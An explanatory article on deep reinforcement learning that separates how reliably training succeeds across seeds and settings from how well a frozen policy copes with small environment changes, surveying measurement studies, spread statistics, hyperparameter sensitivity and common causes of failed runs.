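# Training robustness and model robustness in deep reinforcement learning

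## Two ways deep reinforcement learning can be fragile

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program acts, observes what follows, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the decisions, so the program can work from raw input such as camera images or screen pixels. Researchers have used the method to train robots and game-playing programs.

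People who work with deep reinforcement learning systems often call them brittle, meaning one of two things. Sometimes training fails: an engineer reruns the same program with different random numbers, or with one setting slightly changed, and it learns nothing useful. In other cases training goes well, but the finished system breaks down later when something small in its surroundings changes. An engineer can spot a failed training run from its score and start again, but can't tell from a good score whether the finished system has the second problem.

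### An Atari game as the example

Atari video games became a standard test for the field after Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play seven of them from the screen alone. One was Pong, a simple table tennis game in which two paddles move up and down to hit a ball back and forth.

The *environment* is the game, running in an emulator (software that imitates the old console). At each step the program receives an *observation*, which in the set-up of Mnih and colleagues is the last four frames of the screen, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. It answers with an *action*, one of the moves the joystick allows. The *reward* is the change in the score: plus one for a point won, minus one for a point lost. A full game is an *episode*, and the total reward collected over it is the *return*. Pong ends when one side has 21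 points, so the return lies between −21 and 21. (During learning, most algorithms count later rewards for slightly less than early ones.)

Here the *policy*, the rule that maps observations to actions, is a neural network, and learning consists of adjusting its weights to increase the return. Nobody labels the right action, and a reward may arrive thousands of steps after the action that led to it. The network's own actions also determine what data it gets next. If it starts always moving left, its data will come mostly from the left side of the screen, and it can get stuck there.

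A *training procedure* consists of the algorithm, the network design and the settings. Settings chosen before training are *hyperparameters*, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each correction. Each complete execution of the procedure is a *run* and produces one policy. Much of a run is random, including the initial weights and the exploratory moves, and the *seed* is the number that fixes these random choices. *GzDRL* (2026), which describes a training platform built on the robot simulator Gazebo, includes an experiment that shows how much the seed can affect learning. Five runs of a simulated hovering task with the same seed produced learning curves that coincided, while the curves from five runs that differed only in their seeds spread widely.

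A few algorithms turn up again and again in this research:

- DQN (deep Q-network), the algorithm of Mnih and colleagues, trains a network to predict the return that each possible action will lead to, and then plays the action with the highest prediction.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, adjusts the policy directly, alternating between collecting fresh experience and making several passes of improvement over it.
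- SAC (soft actor-critic), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) describe in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, reuses old experience and trains the policy to succeed while acting as randomly as possible.
- Model-based agents, such as Dreamer, learn to predict how the environment will respond and use those predictions to plan.

### Two definitions in one notation

A training procedure A takes an environment e, hyperparameters h and a seed s, and produces a policy π = A(e, h, s). The expected return of a policy π in an environment e, written J(π, e), is its average score over very many episodes.

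**Training robustness** is the degree to which J(A(e, h, s), e) stays high as s, h and e vary, with a policy trained from scratch each time. The environment e appears twice because each policy is tested in the environment where it was trained.

**Model robustness** is the degree to which J(π, e′) stays high when the weights of π are frozen and e′ differs slightly from the original environment e. Testing a policy in a changed environment without further training is called a *zero-shot test*.

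The same change to a game can be used to test either training robustness or model robustness. Suppose a researcher makes the ball in Pong a little faster. They can test the training procedure by training a new network on the faster game and measuring its score, or test the policy by running a network trained at the original speed on the faster game.

Here, "model" means the trained network. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, it usually means a description of the environment's dynamics, which determine what happens after a given action. DQN is "model-free" in that sense because it never builds such a description, although every run of it produces a model in the sense used here. When Haarnoja and colleagues mention policies that are robust to model errors, they mean errors in the dynamics. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) also use "model" for the dynamics in *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark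 of algorithms meant to produce robust policies. Their notation for return is close to the one above, but they split the environment into its dynamics and its reward.

Both definitions are imprecise. "Stays high" can refer to average or worst-case performance, and a procedure that usually works may do well by the first standard and poorly by the second. "Slightly" has no agreed measure either, so whoever designs the test decides whether making a ball ten per cent faster is a small change or creates a different game. Some changes are also uninformative. For example, changing only the reward alters a frozen policy's score without affecting its play, because the policy no longer learns from reward.

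A policy can also be unaffected by a change in its environment because it performed badly to begin with. A network that never learned Pong loses every point, whatever the speed of the ball. Its score does not drop, but it was never high, so it would be a mistake to call the network robust. Judging a claim of model robustness therefore requires the score in the original environment as well as the size of the drop.

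Training robustness is also a property of an algorithm, while model robustness is a property of a trained network, and this affects how much testing a claim requires. Testing one frozen network can show that it copes with a faster ball. To show that PPO tends to produce networks that cope, a researcher has to train several with different seeds, freeze each one and test them all. Chen and colleagues do roughly this. They start each algorithm on the same original task and train it by its own method with five seeds; for some algorithms, that method includes disturbing the environment. They then freeze the policies and test them all under the same altered conditions, with 20 episodes per condition.

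### The four combinations

Since one property can hold without the other, there are four possible cases.

| | The frozen policy copes with small changes | The frozen policy fails under small changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Training succeeds consistently** | SAC: similar scores across seeds in simulation, and a robot that learned on flat ground and then managed slopes and steps | Pong: many algorithms learn to win, but their policies follow the opponent's paddle and falter when it behaves differently |
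| **Training often fails** | Training against an adversary: hard to stabilise, but a successful run can give a policy that withstands disturbances | A pendulum controller that fails to learn in three runs out of ten, and whose seven successes fail with a heavier pendulum (partly invented) |

The evidence behind these examples is uneven. For SAC, Haarnoja and colleagues trained five instances with different seeds on each of several simulated tasks and found similar performance across seeds on each task. They also trained Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk in about two hours, directly on the hardware. Although it had walked only on flat ground, it went up and down a slope, pushed through a pile of wooden blocks and stepped down stairs without further training. The researchers credit this to the randomness that SAC encourages during training. That explanation is plausible, but the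 robot trial was a demonstration that reported no success rates and did not include a robot trained by another algorithm for comparison. The seed and terrain results also come from different tasks.

The Pong example is better supported. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents trained on the game came to rely on the opponent's paddle. The computer moves this paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's position indicates the ball's height. An agent can therefore return the ball perfectly by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and its training score does not show this. Hiding the opponent or changing how it moves lowers the agent's score.

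Adversarial training means training a policy against disturbances chosen to hurt it, often by a second network that learns at the same time. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) identifies stability as a significant problem for this approach, because each network's improvement changes the other's task and makes learning harder. However, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) reported in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that their adversary made training more stable and also made the policy more tolerant of changes in test conditions such as friction or mass. They listed these as two separate results, an early example of researchers distinguishing the two properties.

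In the last cell, the failure rate of three in ten is a real result from an essay discussed below, but the heavier pendulum is made up to complete the case.

### One procedure for many games, or one policy for many games

These two ideas often get mixed up with a third, the ability of one network to play many games. Mnih and colleagues used the same network design, learning algorithm and hyperparameters on all seven of their games, and wrote that the approach was "robust enough to work on a variety of games". It beat all earlier methods on six of them and an expert human player on three. This is evidence of training robustness, with e ranging over seven games and h held fixed. It doesn't show that any one network could play all seven, because the procedure trained a separate network from scratch for each game. Alex Irpan (2018) notes in the essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work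 Yet* that a network DQN has trained on one Atari game won't generalize to other games, because nobody trained it to.

The usual headline number in Atari research, a median score over 57 games, also describes the training procedure. Each game has its own network, and the median does not measure how any of these networks would perform if its game changed. People can obscure this by saying that "a single model" learned to play Atari when they mean that a single procedure trained 57 networks.

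Model robustness does not require one policy to play many games. Pong with a faster ball is a variation on Pong, but Space Invaders is a different task, so a Pong network's failure at it is not evidence of fragility.

### How the two complaints came apart

The best-known statement of both complaints is an essay Irpan published in February 2018, while working on robotics at Google. The essay puts them under consecutive headings. The first is a warning that a system that seems to work may only have overfitted to odd patterns in its environment. The second begins "Even Ignoring Generalization Issues" and continues with the claim that results are unstable and hard to reproduce. The essay therefore already treated the problems as distinct and additive.

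Irpan illustrated overfitting with an experiment from his own project, a two-player mathematical game with a known optimal strategy. A policy trained against an optimal opponent performed well, but its performance dropped against an opponent that played less than optimally. Another example came from laser tag, where researchers had trained pairs of agents together in five runs that differed only in the seed. Within each pair, the agents learned to approach and shoot each other, but that behaviour disappeared when the researchers matched players from different runs. Although the runs differed only in the seed, this experiment tested model robustness rather than training robustness. Training had succeeded in every run, and the different seeds supplied unfamiliar opponents, which are part of a player's environment in a two-player game.

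Irpan's central example of instability was a pendulum that the program must hold upright by applying torque. The problem is tiny, with three numbers as input and one as output. Irpan ran a correct implementation ten times with identical hyperparameters and different seeds, and three of the runs failed. The implementation had taken six weeks to get right instead of the expected two or three, partly because a failed run is hard to interpret. The cause may be a bug, a badly chosen hyperparameter, or just bad luck.

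The complaint about training still holds. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran PPO 100 times on a related task, swinging a pendulum up and balancing it, and about 30% of the runs failed. The match with the older figure is a coincidence, since the algorithm and task both differ and ten runs give only a rough estimate of a failure rate. But the task is easy and PPO is widely used. Tanaka and Mahmood also point out that an engineer can't simply discard a bad run when a system learns while operating in the real world, because ineffective behaviour during the run can itself be dangerous.

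Later researchers defined the distinction more formally, but not all in the same way. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, separate reliability "during training" from reliability "after learning". Their training measures fit training robustness well. They cover swings in performance within a run and differences between runs, which may come from the seed, the hyperparameters or details of the implementation. To measure reliability after learning, they let a fixed policy play repeatedly and see how much its scores vary. This does not yet test model robustness, because the environment stays the same and the scores differ only through chance in the game or in the policy's own choices. A Pong network that tracks the enemy paddle could easily pass such a test by winning a hundred games in a row by nearly the same margin.

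Blüml and colleagues draw a distinction closer to the two definitions above. They split the goal of general agents into designing one algorithm that works across many tasks and getting trained agents to cope with variations of their training task. They study only the second, using HackAtari, a set of altered Atari games.

In *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022) vary both the training seed and the environment. They test whether policies trained by the same procedure with different seeds choose the same actions after someone alters the state of the game, for example by removing a shelter in Space Invaders. Their measure compares actions rather than returns, so a procedure whose policies all fail in the same way rates highly. They found that after 10 million frames, DQN produced competent agents that acted differently from one another,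 while Rainbow, an extension of DQN, produced competent agents that acted alike. The measure can help someone who must explain or predict how a retrained system will behave, but it does not show whether training succeeds or whether a policy keeps its score when the environment changes.

Avery and colleagues also observed that researchers use "stability", "variability", "reliability" and "robustness" with overlapping meanings, but generally reserve "robustness" for performance in changed environments. In 2026, however, Tanaka and Mahmood used "run-to-run robustness" for consistency across seeds, while Chen and colleagues used "robust reinforcement learning" for policies that withstand disturbances after training.

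## Measuring how reliably training succeeds

To measure training robustness, researchers run a training procedure many times, then summarise the spread of the scores and count the runs that failed. They decide beforehand how many runs to make and what may change between them (the seed, the hyperparameters or the task). For years researchers commonly skipped most of this and reported the average of five runs or fewer.

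### Ten runs that looked like two algorithms

HalfCheetah is a standard simulated task in which a flat, two-legged body has to run forward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained ten policies on it with TRPO (trust region policy optimization, a forerunner of PPO), using the same hyperparameters but a different random seed for each. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves, which plot score against training time. The two average curves were far apart. A t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave a p-value of 0.0016. A difference caused only by seeds could therefore be mistaken for a difference between algorithms.

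*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Henderson and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, described this effect for TRPO and for DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient, an algorithm for continuous actions such as joint torques). The researchers investigated it partly because several public codebases contained routines that searched for the best seed.

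The p-value itself means little, because there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and a few of them will look significant by luck. The experiment shows that a misleading comparison can happen, but not how often. Luck is less likely to mislead when the groups are larger. An appendix to *GEP-PG* (2018) describes 40 runs of DDPG on a simple task, driving an underpowered car up a hill. Over 1,000 random draws of two sets of 20 runs, a t-test never showed a significant difference, and a second test showed one at most 5.1% of the time, which is about the false-alarm rate such a test should have.

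In 2018, groups of 20 runs were far from normal practice. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) point out in *How Many Random Seeds?* that Henderson and colleagues used five seeds or fewer, as did every deep reinforcement learning paper they reviewed. Some papers averaged only their best runs, which may show what a procedure can achieve but cannot show how often it works.

### Deciding what may vary

The spread of scores across training runs measures variation due to chance if only the seed changes, and also how much the procedure depends on its settings if the hyperparameters change as well. Chan and colleagues recommend choosing which factors to hold constant and which to vary according to the purpose of the analysis, so that researchers can separate the contribution of each.

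Some of these factors are easy to overlook, such as the algorithm's implementation and the size of the network. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with a policy network of the same shape, and the average returns were 1,939, 834 and 205. When they replaced PPO's policy network, which had two layers of 64 units, with one that had layers of 400 and 300 units, the average return on HalfCheetah fell from 2,201 to −1,180. These are averages of only five runs, but the fall is about six times the standard error of the difference.

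The scale of the reward also affects whether training succeeds. On HalfCheetah, DDPG failed to learn when Henderson and colleagues multiplied all rewards by a factor below 0.01. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so the failure came entirely from the training procedure.

Changing the task can reverse how algorithms rank, so testing on only one task can be misleading. In the same paper, DDPG had the highest average of four algorithms on HalfCheetah and the lowest on three other simulated bodies, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer. TRPO came last on HalfCheetah and first on the other three.

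### Choosing the number of runs

Take an invented algorithm that scores 800 out of 1,000 when it learns its task and 0 when it doesn't, and suppose that it fails in 30% of runs. Five runs will all succeed about 17% of the time, so roughly one research group in six would see no failures. Rarer failures take many more runs to find, as simple multiplication of probabilities shows:

| True failure rate | Chance that five runs all succeed | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
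|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 9 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

Results like the one on HalfCheetah can also easily arise when an algorithm either learns or fails. Suppose three of ten runs of the invented algorithm fail. If the runs are split at random into two groups of five, there is a one in six chance that all three failures land in the same group. The groups then average 800 and 320, even though the algorithm and its settings are identical.

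For comparisons between algorithms, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer use power analysis, which calculates how many runs are needed to detect a difference of a given size. The more the scores vary, the more runs are needed. With scores as variable as those of the invented algorithm, an 80% chance of detecting a 200-point difference in the average requires over 50 runs of each algorithm, according to the usual formula. With five runs of each, the difference would have to be about 650 points to have the same chance of being detected.

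### Measures of spread

Three percentile-based measures of spread recur in this research. The 5th percentile, for example, is the score that 5% of runs fall below.

- The **interquartile range** is the 75th percentile minus the 25th, or the width of the middle half of the scores. Chan and colleagues use it to measure what they call dispersion.
- **Conditional value at risk** is the average score of the worst runs. For a chosen fraction α, it is the expected score given that the score is at or below the α-quantile: CVaR = E[X | X ≤ VaR], where VaR is that quantile. Chan and colleagues took this measure from finance and use it for risk.
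- The **5th-to-95th-percentile range divided by the score range** is the measure Tanaka and Mahmood propose. They call it min-max IPR-90 and compute it as (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (M − m), where M and m are the highest and lowest scores possible on the task. When the limits are unknown, they use the highest and lowest scores in their experiments.

The table applies these measures to 20 runs of the invented algorithm, first with six failures and then with four. One of the measures is the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommended this average in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, and it has become a popular way to summarise results.

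| | 6 of 20 runs score 0, the rest 800 | 4 of 20 runs score 0, the rest 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 560 | 640 |
| Interquartile mean | 720 | 800 |
| Interquartile range | 800 | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk (worst tenth) | 0 | 0 |
| 5th-to-95th-percentile range / score range | 80% | 80% |
| Failure rate | 30% | 20% |

With four failures, the interquartile range is zero and the interquartile mean is 800, the same as if every run had succeeded. Trimming makes both measures insensitive to a few odd runs, so Chan and colleagues pair the interquartile range with conditional value at risk. The 5th-to-95th-percentile range does reflect the failures, but it is 80% in both columns and would still be 80% with ten failures. None of the three measures of spread can replace a count of failures.

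Agarwal and colleagues also recommended the optimality gap, the average amount by which runs fall short of a target score. With a target of 800, the gap is 240 in the first column and 160 in the second, so it does reflect the number of failures. Another of their tools, the performance profile, shows the share of runs that reach each score. It would show both clusters and their sizes, but Tanaka and Mahmood object that reading a separate plot for every algorithm and task soon becomes laborious.

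The relative size of the spread also depends on what it is divided by. Chan and colleagues divide it by the algorithm's own range of performance, roughly the distance from its starting score to its 95th percentile. Tanaka and Mahmood divide it by the range of the task. If a weak algorithm starts at 0 and ends between 80 and 120 on a task scored out of 1,000, its 40-point spread is 33% of its own range but 4% of the task's. The first figure is more useful for judging whether the algorithm is erratic for its level, and the second for judging how many points a user could gain or lose by luck.

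Chan and colleagues also measure instability within a run. They take the change in score from one evaluation to the next, which removes the upward trend of learning, and compute the interquartile range of those changes over a sliding window. To measure risk, they average the worst drops from one evaluation to the next and, separately, the worst drawdowns, which are falls from the highest score so far. An engineer who has to stop training at a fixed time needs these figures, because a run that peaked at 800 may have fallen to 300 by then.

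### Why an error bar is not a measure of spread

Many plots of learning curves show an average with a shaded band around it, and the band is often the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of runs. The standard error estimates how far the average of these runs is likely to be from the average of infinitely many. A confidence interval expresses the same uncertainty as a range with a stated level of confidence.

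Neither the standard error nor the confidence interval describes how much individual runs differ. The 20 runs with six failures have a mean of 560 and a standard error of about 84, so the standard error band extends from 476 to 644. A 95% confidence interval for the mean extends from about 384 to 736. No run scored within either range, yet an engineer planning to train one policy would reasonably expect about 560 points from the plot.

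The band also shrinks with more runs. With 2,000 runs and the same failure rate, the standard error would be about 8 points, yet 30% of policies would still be useless. This is Tanaka and Mahmood's main objection to reporting standard errors as a measure of variation, and Chan and colleagues reject confidence intervals as a measure of dispersion on similar grounds. Both groups still accept these statistics for their proper purpose of showing how uncertain an average is.

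Standard deviation measures spread and does not shrink with more runs, but it suits scores that follow a bell curve. In the invented example it is about 376, so a band of one standard deviation around the mean runs from 184 to 936. That band misses all six failures and extends well above the best run. Tanaka and Mahmood found that the band also missed the failed runs when they trained PPO on pendulum-swingup, the task with about 30% failures.

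This task was not an exception. In normality tests, only about 32% of the score distributions from the PPO and SAC experiments were compatible with a bell curve. Many of the rest had a long tail or two peaks.

Averaging learning curves point by point can also produce a curve that no run followed. If half the runs jump from 0 to 800 early and the other half jump late, the average rises to 400, stays there, and then rises to 800. Tanaka and Mahmood instead plot every run faintly and highlight the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

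### Counting failures

To count failures, a researcher has to define what counts as one, preferably before seeing the results. This is easy on pendulum-swingup, because the failed runs cluster around zero. On other tasks, a policy can score fairly well without doing what the designers wanted. In Swimmer, a chain of links has to propel itself through a fluid, but Henderson and colleagues found that a policy can get a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. In their comparison, PPO averaged 107 and TRPO 214, so a rising learning curve could come from a policy that had not learned to swim. They found a similar problem in Hopper, where DDPG learned to survive until the time limit and collect the bonus for not falling over.

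They recommend showing demonstrations of the learned behaviour along with the returns. This is hard for hundreds of runs, but watching one policy from each cluster of scores is often enough to decide what score should count as success.

### What a hundred runs per task show

Tanaka and Mahmood applied their measure to an unusually large set of runs. They trained PPO and SAC on 59 simulated control tasks, 48 from the DeepMind Control Suite and 11 from the MuJoCo collection, with 100 seeds per task. Each PPO run lasted 10 million steps and each SAC run 1 million. They then ran two model-based algorithms, TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2, on the 48 DeepMind tasks. All four algorithms used fixed default settings, so differences between runs of one algorithm on one task come from the seed.

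A run's score in this study is its average return over the whole of training. A run that learns late therefore scores lower than one that learns early, even if both end up equally good. The table gives the averages as percentages of the score range:

| | PPO | SAC | TD-MPC | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per run | 10 million | 1 million | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Score of the median run, 48 tasks | 28.9% | 26.4% | 39.8% | 40.7% |
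| Score of the 5th-percentile run, 48 tasks | 20.6% | 22.2% | 33.7% | 32.6% |
| 5th-to-95th-percentile range, 21 tasks | 29.3% | 19.9% | 12.0% | 18.2% |
| Tasks on which the 95th-percentile run scores under 200 of 1,000 | 26 | 24 | 17 | 19 |

TD-MPC had the smallest spread, well under half of PPO's. Some runs learned late, but that doesn't fully explain the gap, because over the last 100,000 steps TD-MPC's spread was 10.5% and PPO's was 33.4%.

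The spread row covers only 21 of the 48 tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood left out every task on which at least one algorithm's 95th-percentile run scored below 200. Otherwise, an algorithm could have a low spread because it failed every time. The last row shows that on 17 of the 48 tasks, even TD-MPC's 95th-percentile run scored below 200, a fifth of the maximum. Its small spread therefore describes only tasks it could learn within half a million training steps.

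The comparison is also less even than it looks in the table. TD-MPC ran with its published settings, which include special values for the hardest bodies, a humanoid and a dog, while PPO used the same settings for every task. Some of TD-MPC's advantage could therefore come from tuning rather than the algorithm, and running 100 seeds per task cannot separate the two.

On Atari, the same researchers compared DQN with its extension Rainbow, using 100 runs on each of five games. Rainbow's median run averaged 56.7% of the score range and DQN's 23.2%. Even Rainbow's 5th-percentile run, at 48.8%, beat DQN's 95th-percentile run, at 28.4%. But the spreads were similar, 14.3% for Rainbow and 17.4% for DQN, so the improvements to DQN had raised scores without making them much more predictable. Using different measures, Chan and colleagues had similarly found in 2019 that the algorithms with the best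 median performance were not always the most reliable, both among five continuous-control algorithms and among four relatives of DQN on 60 Atari games.

Tanaka and Mahmood based their target for the spread on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. They trained networks 100 times each on recognising handwritten digits, classifying small photographs and detecting objects in images. No run collapsed, and the largest spread was 5%, less than half of TD-MPC's 12%. They suggest 5% as a reasonable target.

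The yardstick is rough. Accuracy on a well-studied image set is a different kind of score from the return averaged over a whole training run, and the image tasks were ones on which the networks were known to do well. Still, the absence of a single collapse in hundreds of runs contrasts sharply with PPO's record on pendulum-swingup. (Tanaka and Mahmood also found that normalizing activity inside the network narrowed PPO's spread but not SAC's.)

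### How much an algorithm depends on tuning

All of these spreads come from runs with fixed hyperparameters. An algorithm might be consistent across seeds and still need new hyperparameter values for every task, and finding them takes many extra runs. The number of hyperparameters has also grown, from 16 in DQN to 25 in Rainbow, according to *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024).

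Adkins and colleagues measure how much an algorithm gains from tuning it to each environment separately. They average the returns over a whole run and over many seeds. Then they rescale the results within each environment so that 0 is the 5th percentile of all scores observed there and 1 is the 95th. The rescaling is needed because good returns on HalfCheetah are orders of magnitude larger than good returns on Swimmer. The sensitivity of an algorithm is the difference between two averages:

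sensitivity = (average over environments of the best score any setting achieves there) − (best average score any single setting achieves across all environments)

An invented case with two environments and three settings shows how it works.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Setting B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Setting C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

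Someone who tunes separately picks A for the first environment and B for the second, and averages 0.95. Someone who has to use one setting everywhere picks C and gets 0.7. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.25. It would be zero if one setting were the best in both environments, even if every other setting were terrible. The measure therefore reflects the need to retune for each new environment rather than how hard it is to find a good setting.

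Adkins and colleagues applied this measure of hyperparameter sensitivity to PPO and six variants, each of which normalizes some quantity during training. They tested 625 settings, combining five values for each of four hyperparameters, and ran each algorithm 200 times with every setting on each of five simulated bodies, for more than 4.3 million runs in total. No variant both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity, although many practitioners believed that normalization makes PPO easier to tune. The three variants that normalize the advantage (an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average) raised both the score and the sensitivity, and in two of them sensitivity rose more than the score. A researcher who compared only tuned scores would have counted all three as improvements, although part of the gain was available only to people with the resources to tune.

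A second measure is the number of hyperparameters a user must tune for each environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. For some variants, tuning three of the four hyperparameters gave nearly all the benefit, while for others the score kept rising with each additional one tuned.

Both measures depend on the choice of environments, as Adkins and colleagues acknowledge, and adding a few easy ones could make an algorithm look less sensitive. Their conclusions held when they left out each of the five bodies in turn. The treatment of failed runs is a more serious limitation for judging training robustness. They discarded any setting for which more than 10% of runs diverged, meaning that training broke down numerically, and averaged the other settings over only the runs that did not diverge. A setting that diverges in one of twelve runs therefore gets the same score as one that never diverges,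 if it performs equally well in the other eleven. The sensitivity score therefore has to be read together with the chosen setting's failure rate.

### Which settings matter, and how tuning reorders algorithms

The largest recent collection of runs comes from offline learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour without acting in the environment during training. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets for *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They tried about 200 hyperparameter settings for most combinations of algorithm and dataset. Some of the algorithms use rewards, and others only imitate the recorded actions.

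Scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds in 92% of the combinations analysed, or 83% with outlying settings removed. Among the best quarter of settings, however, the two kinds of variation were about equal. So once someone has found a good region of settings, the seed matters about as much as further tuning.

Offline results may understate how much the seed matters in ordinary reinforcement learning, because when the dataset is fixed, an unlucky start cannot worsen the data the policy later learns from.

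To see which hyperparameters mattered, Omi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between each one and the score, then its share of the sum of these correlations. Usually one to three hyperparameters accounted for most of the sum. For BCQ, an algorithm that keeps its actions close to the recorded ones, the top three made up about 71% on continuous control, compared with 27% if all had mattered equally. On Atari, the learning rate had the largest share for every algorithm tested. On continuous control, the leading hyperparameter was the discount factor (how much later rewards count) for one algorithm, the network width for another, and the number of denoising steps for a third. It also often changed between datasets, so an engineer who tunes only the learning rate may miss the most important hyperparameter.

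Rank correlation detects a steady rise or fall in scores, but many hyperparameters work best at a middle value. If scores rise and then fall by equal amounts as the learning rate grows, the correlation is close to zero even though the learning rate strongly affects them. The shares are therefore more reliable for identifying hyperparameters that matter than for ruling out those that don't. They also don't capture interactions between hyperparameters, such as a large network that works only with a small learning rate.

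Tuning changed the ranking of the algorithms as well as their scores. On 49 datasets, Omi and colleagues compared the original implementations, run with published or recommended settings, with versions they had tuned themselves. BCQ ranked above IQL, another offline algorithm, with the original settings but below it after tuning. On continuous control, 25 to 50 trials captured most of the possible improvement in score, but the ranking of the algorithms took more trials to settle.

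The choice of tasks also reversed rankings. Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets from their 57 continuous-control datasets. An algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both of their summary measures in 24.7% of subsets of ten datasets and 15.5% of subsets of 20. By searching the subsets, they also found, for each of three algorithms, small benchmarks on which it clearly came first. These sizes were realistic, since the main continuous-control comparison in one well-known offline reinforcement learning paper used 12 datasets. No number of seeds would have corrected the rankings, because a selection of datasets can be unrepresentative even when the average on each dataset is exact.

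Omi and colleagues advise that published comparisons report the range of settings searched, the number of trials, the rule for choosing the best settings and the full list of tasks. Without these, readers cannot tell whether a new algorithm scored higher because it was better or because its inventors tuned it more thoroughly than its rivals.

### What a study with few runs can support

Few groups have the compute for experiments of this size, so many studies will continue to rely on three to five seeds. Tanaka and Mahmood used 59 billion environment steps for the PPO part of their study alone, and they concede that their approach is poorly suited to cases where a single run takes a very large amount of compute, as with large language models.

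Five runs can be enough to compare two algorithms if the gap between them is much larger than the spread across runs. On the five Atari games, Rainbow's near-worst runs beat DQN's near-best runs on average, so a few seeds would almost certainly have ranked them correctly. But a few runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. A large gap is easier to trust when someone has already used many runs to measure how much similar algorithms vary on the same task.

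One failure in five runs is enough to show that a training procedure does not always work. Five successes in five runs are much weaker evidence that it does, because the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 successes in a row, that upper limit falls to about 3%.

A small study can sometimes make up for having few seeds by using many tasks. Five runs on each of 50 tasks give 250 runs, which may be enough to estimate an algorithm's average over the suite quite precisely. Agarwal and colleagues designed their interquartile mean and its confidence interval for this situation. The result applies to the suite as a whole, and someone who needs a policy for one of the 50 tasks still has only five runs from which to judge the algorithm on that task.

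Having few runs affects estimates of spread most. On average, the interval between the worst and best of five runs contains only two-thirds of the scores the procedure would produce in the long run, so a 5th-to-95th-percentile range computed from five runs will usually be too narrow. Tanaka and Mahmood still prefer this range to a standard deviation for five runs, because it stays closer to the observed scores. But with so few runs, researchers can report every score. A reader learns more about the procedure from the scores 810, 795, 0, 805 and 790 than from an average of 640 with an error bar.

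## Making training more reliable

A reinforcement learning agent's own actions determine its training data, and it has to estimate many of the targets it learns from, whereas an image classifier trains on a fixed set of pictures with correct labels. These differences cause several common training failures, and rewards that are badly scaled or too rare cause others.

### Why runs fail

Because the policy collects its own training data, one bad update can degrade the data needed to correct it. If an update makes a walking robot prone to falling, the next batch of experience consists mostly of falls and contains little about walking. PPO limits the damage by clipping its objective. With the common setting of 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in a good action's probability once the action is 20% more likely than it was under the policy that collected the data. DQN, SAC and Dreamer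 instead store past experience and train on samples from it, so a period of poor performance does not replace all the earlier data.

Value estimates, which predict the return from a given situation onwards, are similarly circular. Most algorithms train each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation, so an error in one estimate passes into others. DQN also tends to overestimate values, because its target uses the highest estimate among the available actions. If four actions are each worth 10 and the network rates them at 8, 9, 11 and 12, the target uses 12. SAC counters this by training two value networks and using the lower estimate. Dreamer pulls its value network's estimates towards those made with a slowly moving average of the network's weights.

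The scale of the rewards affects training because, with a squared-error loss, the correction to a network's prediction is proportional to its error. If the network starts by predicting zero, a reward of 10,000 produces a correction 10,000 times larger than a reward of 1 does. A learning rate that suits one task can therefore make training diverge or stall on another.

Rewards can also be so rare that the agent never finds one. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example from the video game Minecraft, where a player breaks a block by holding a button down for hundreds of steps. An untrained policy that picks at random among 25 actions would have to pick the same one 400 times in a row, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. A common way to encourage exploration is to add an entropy term to the objective, which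 rewards the policy for choosing actions randomly (*Entropy-Aware Model Initialization for Effective Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). That can't help here, because a policy that picks all 25 actions equally often already has the highest possible entropy. Hafner and colleagues instead followed earlier researchers in changing the task so that blocks break faster.

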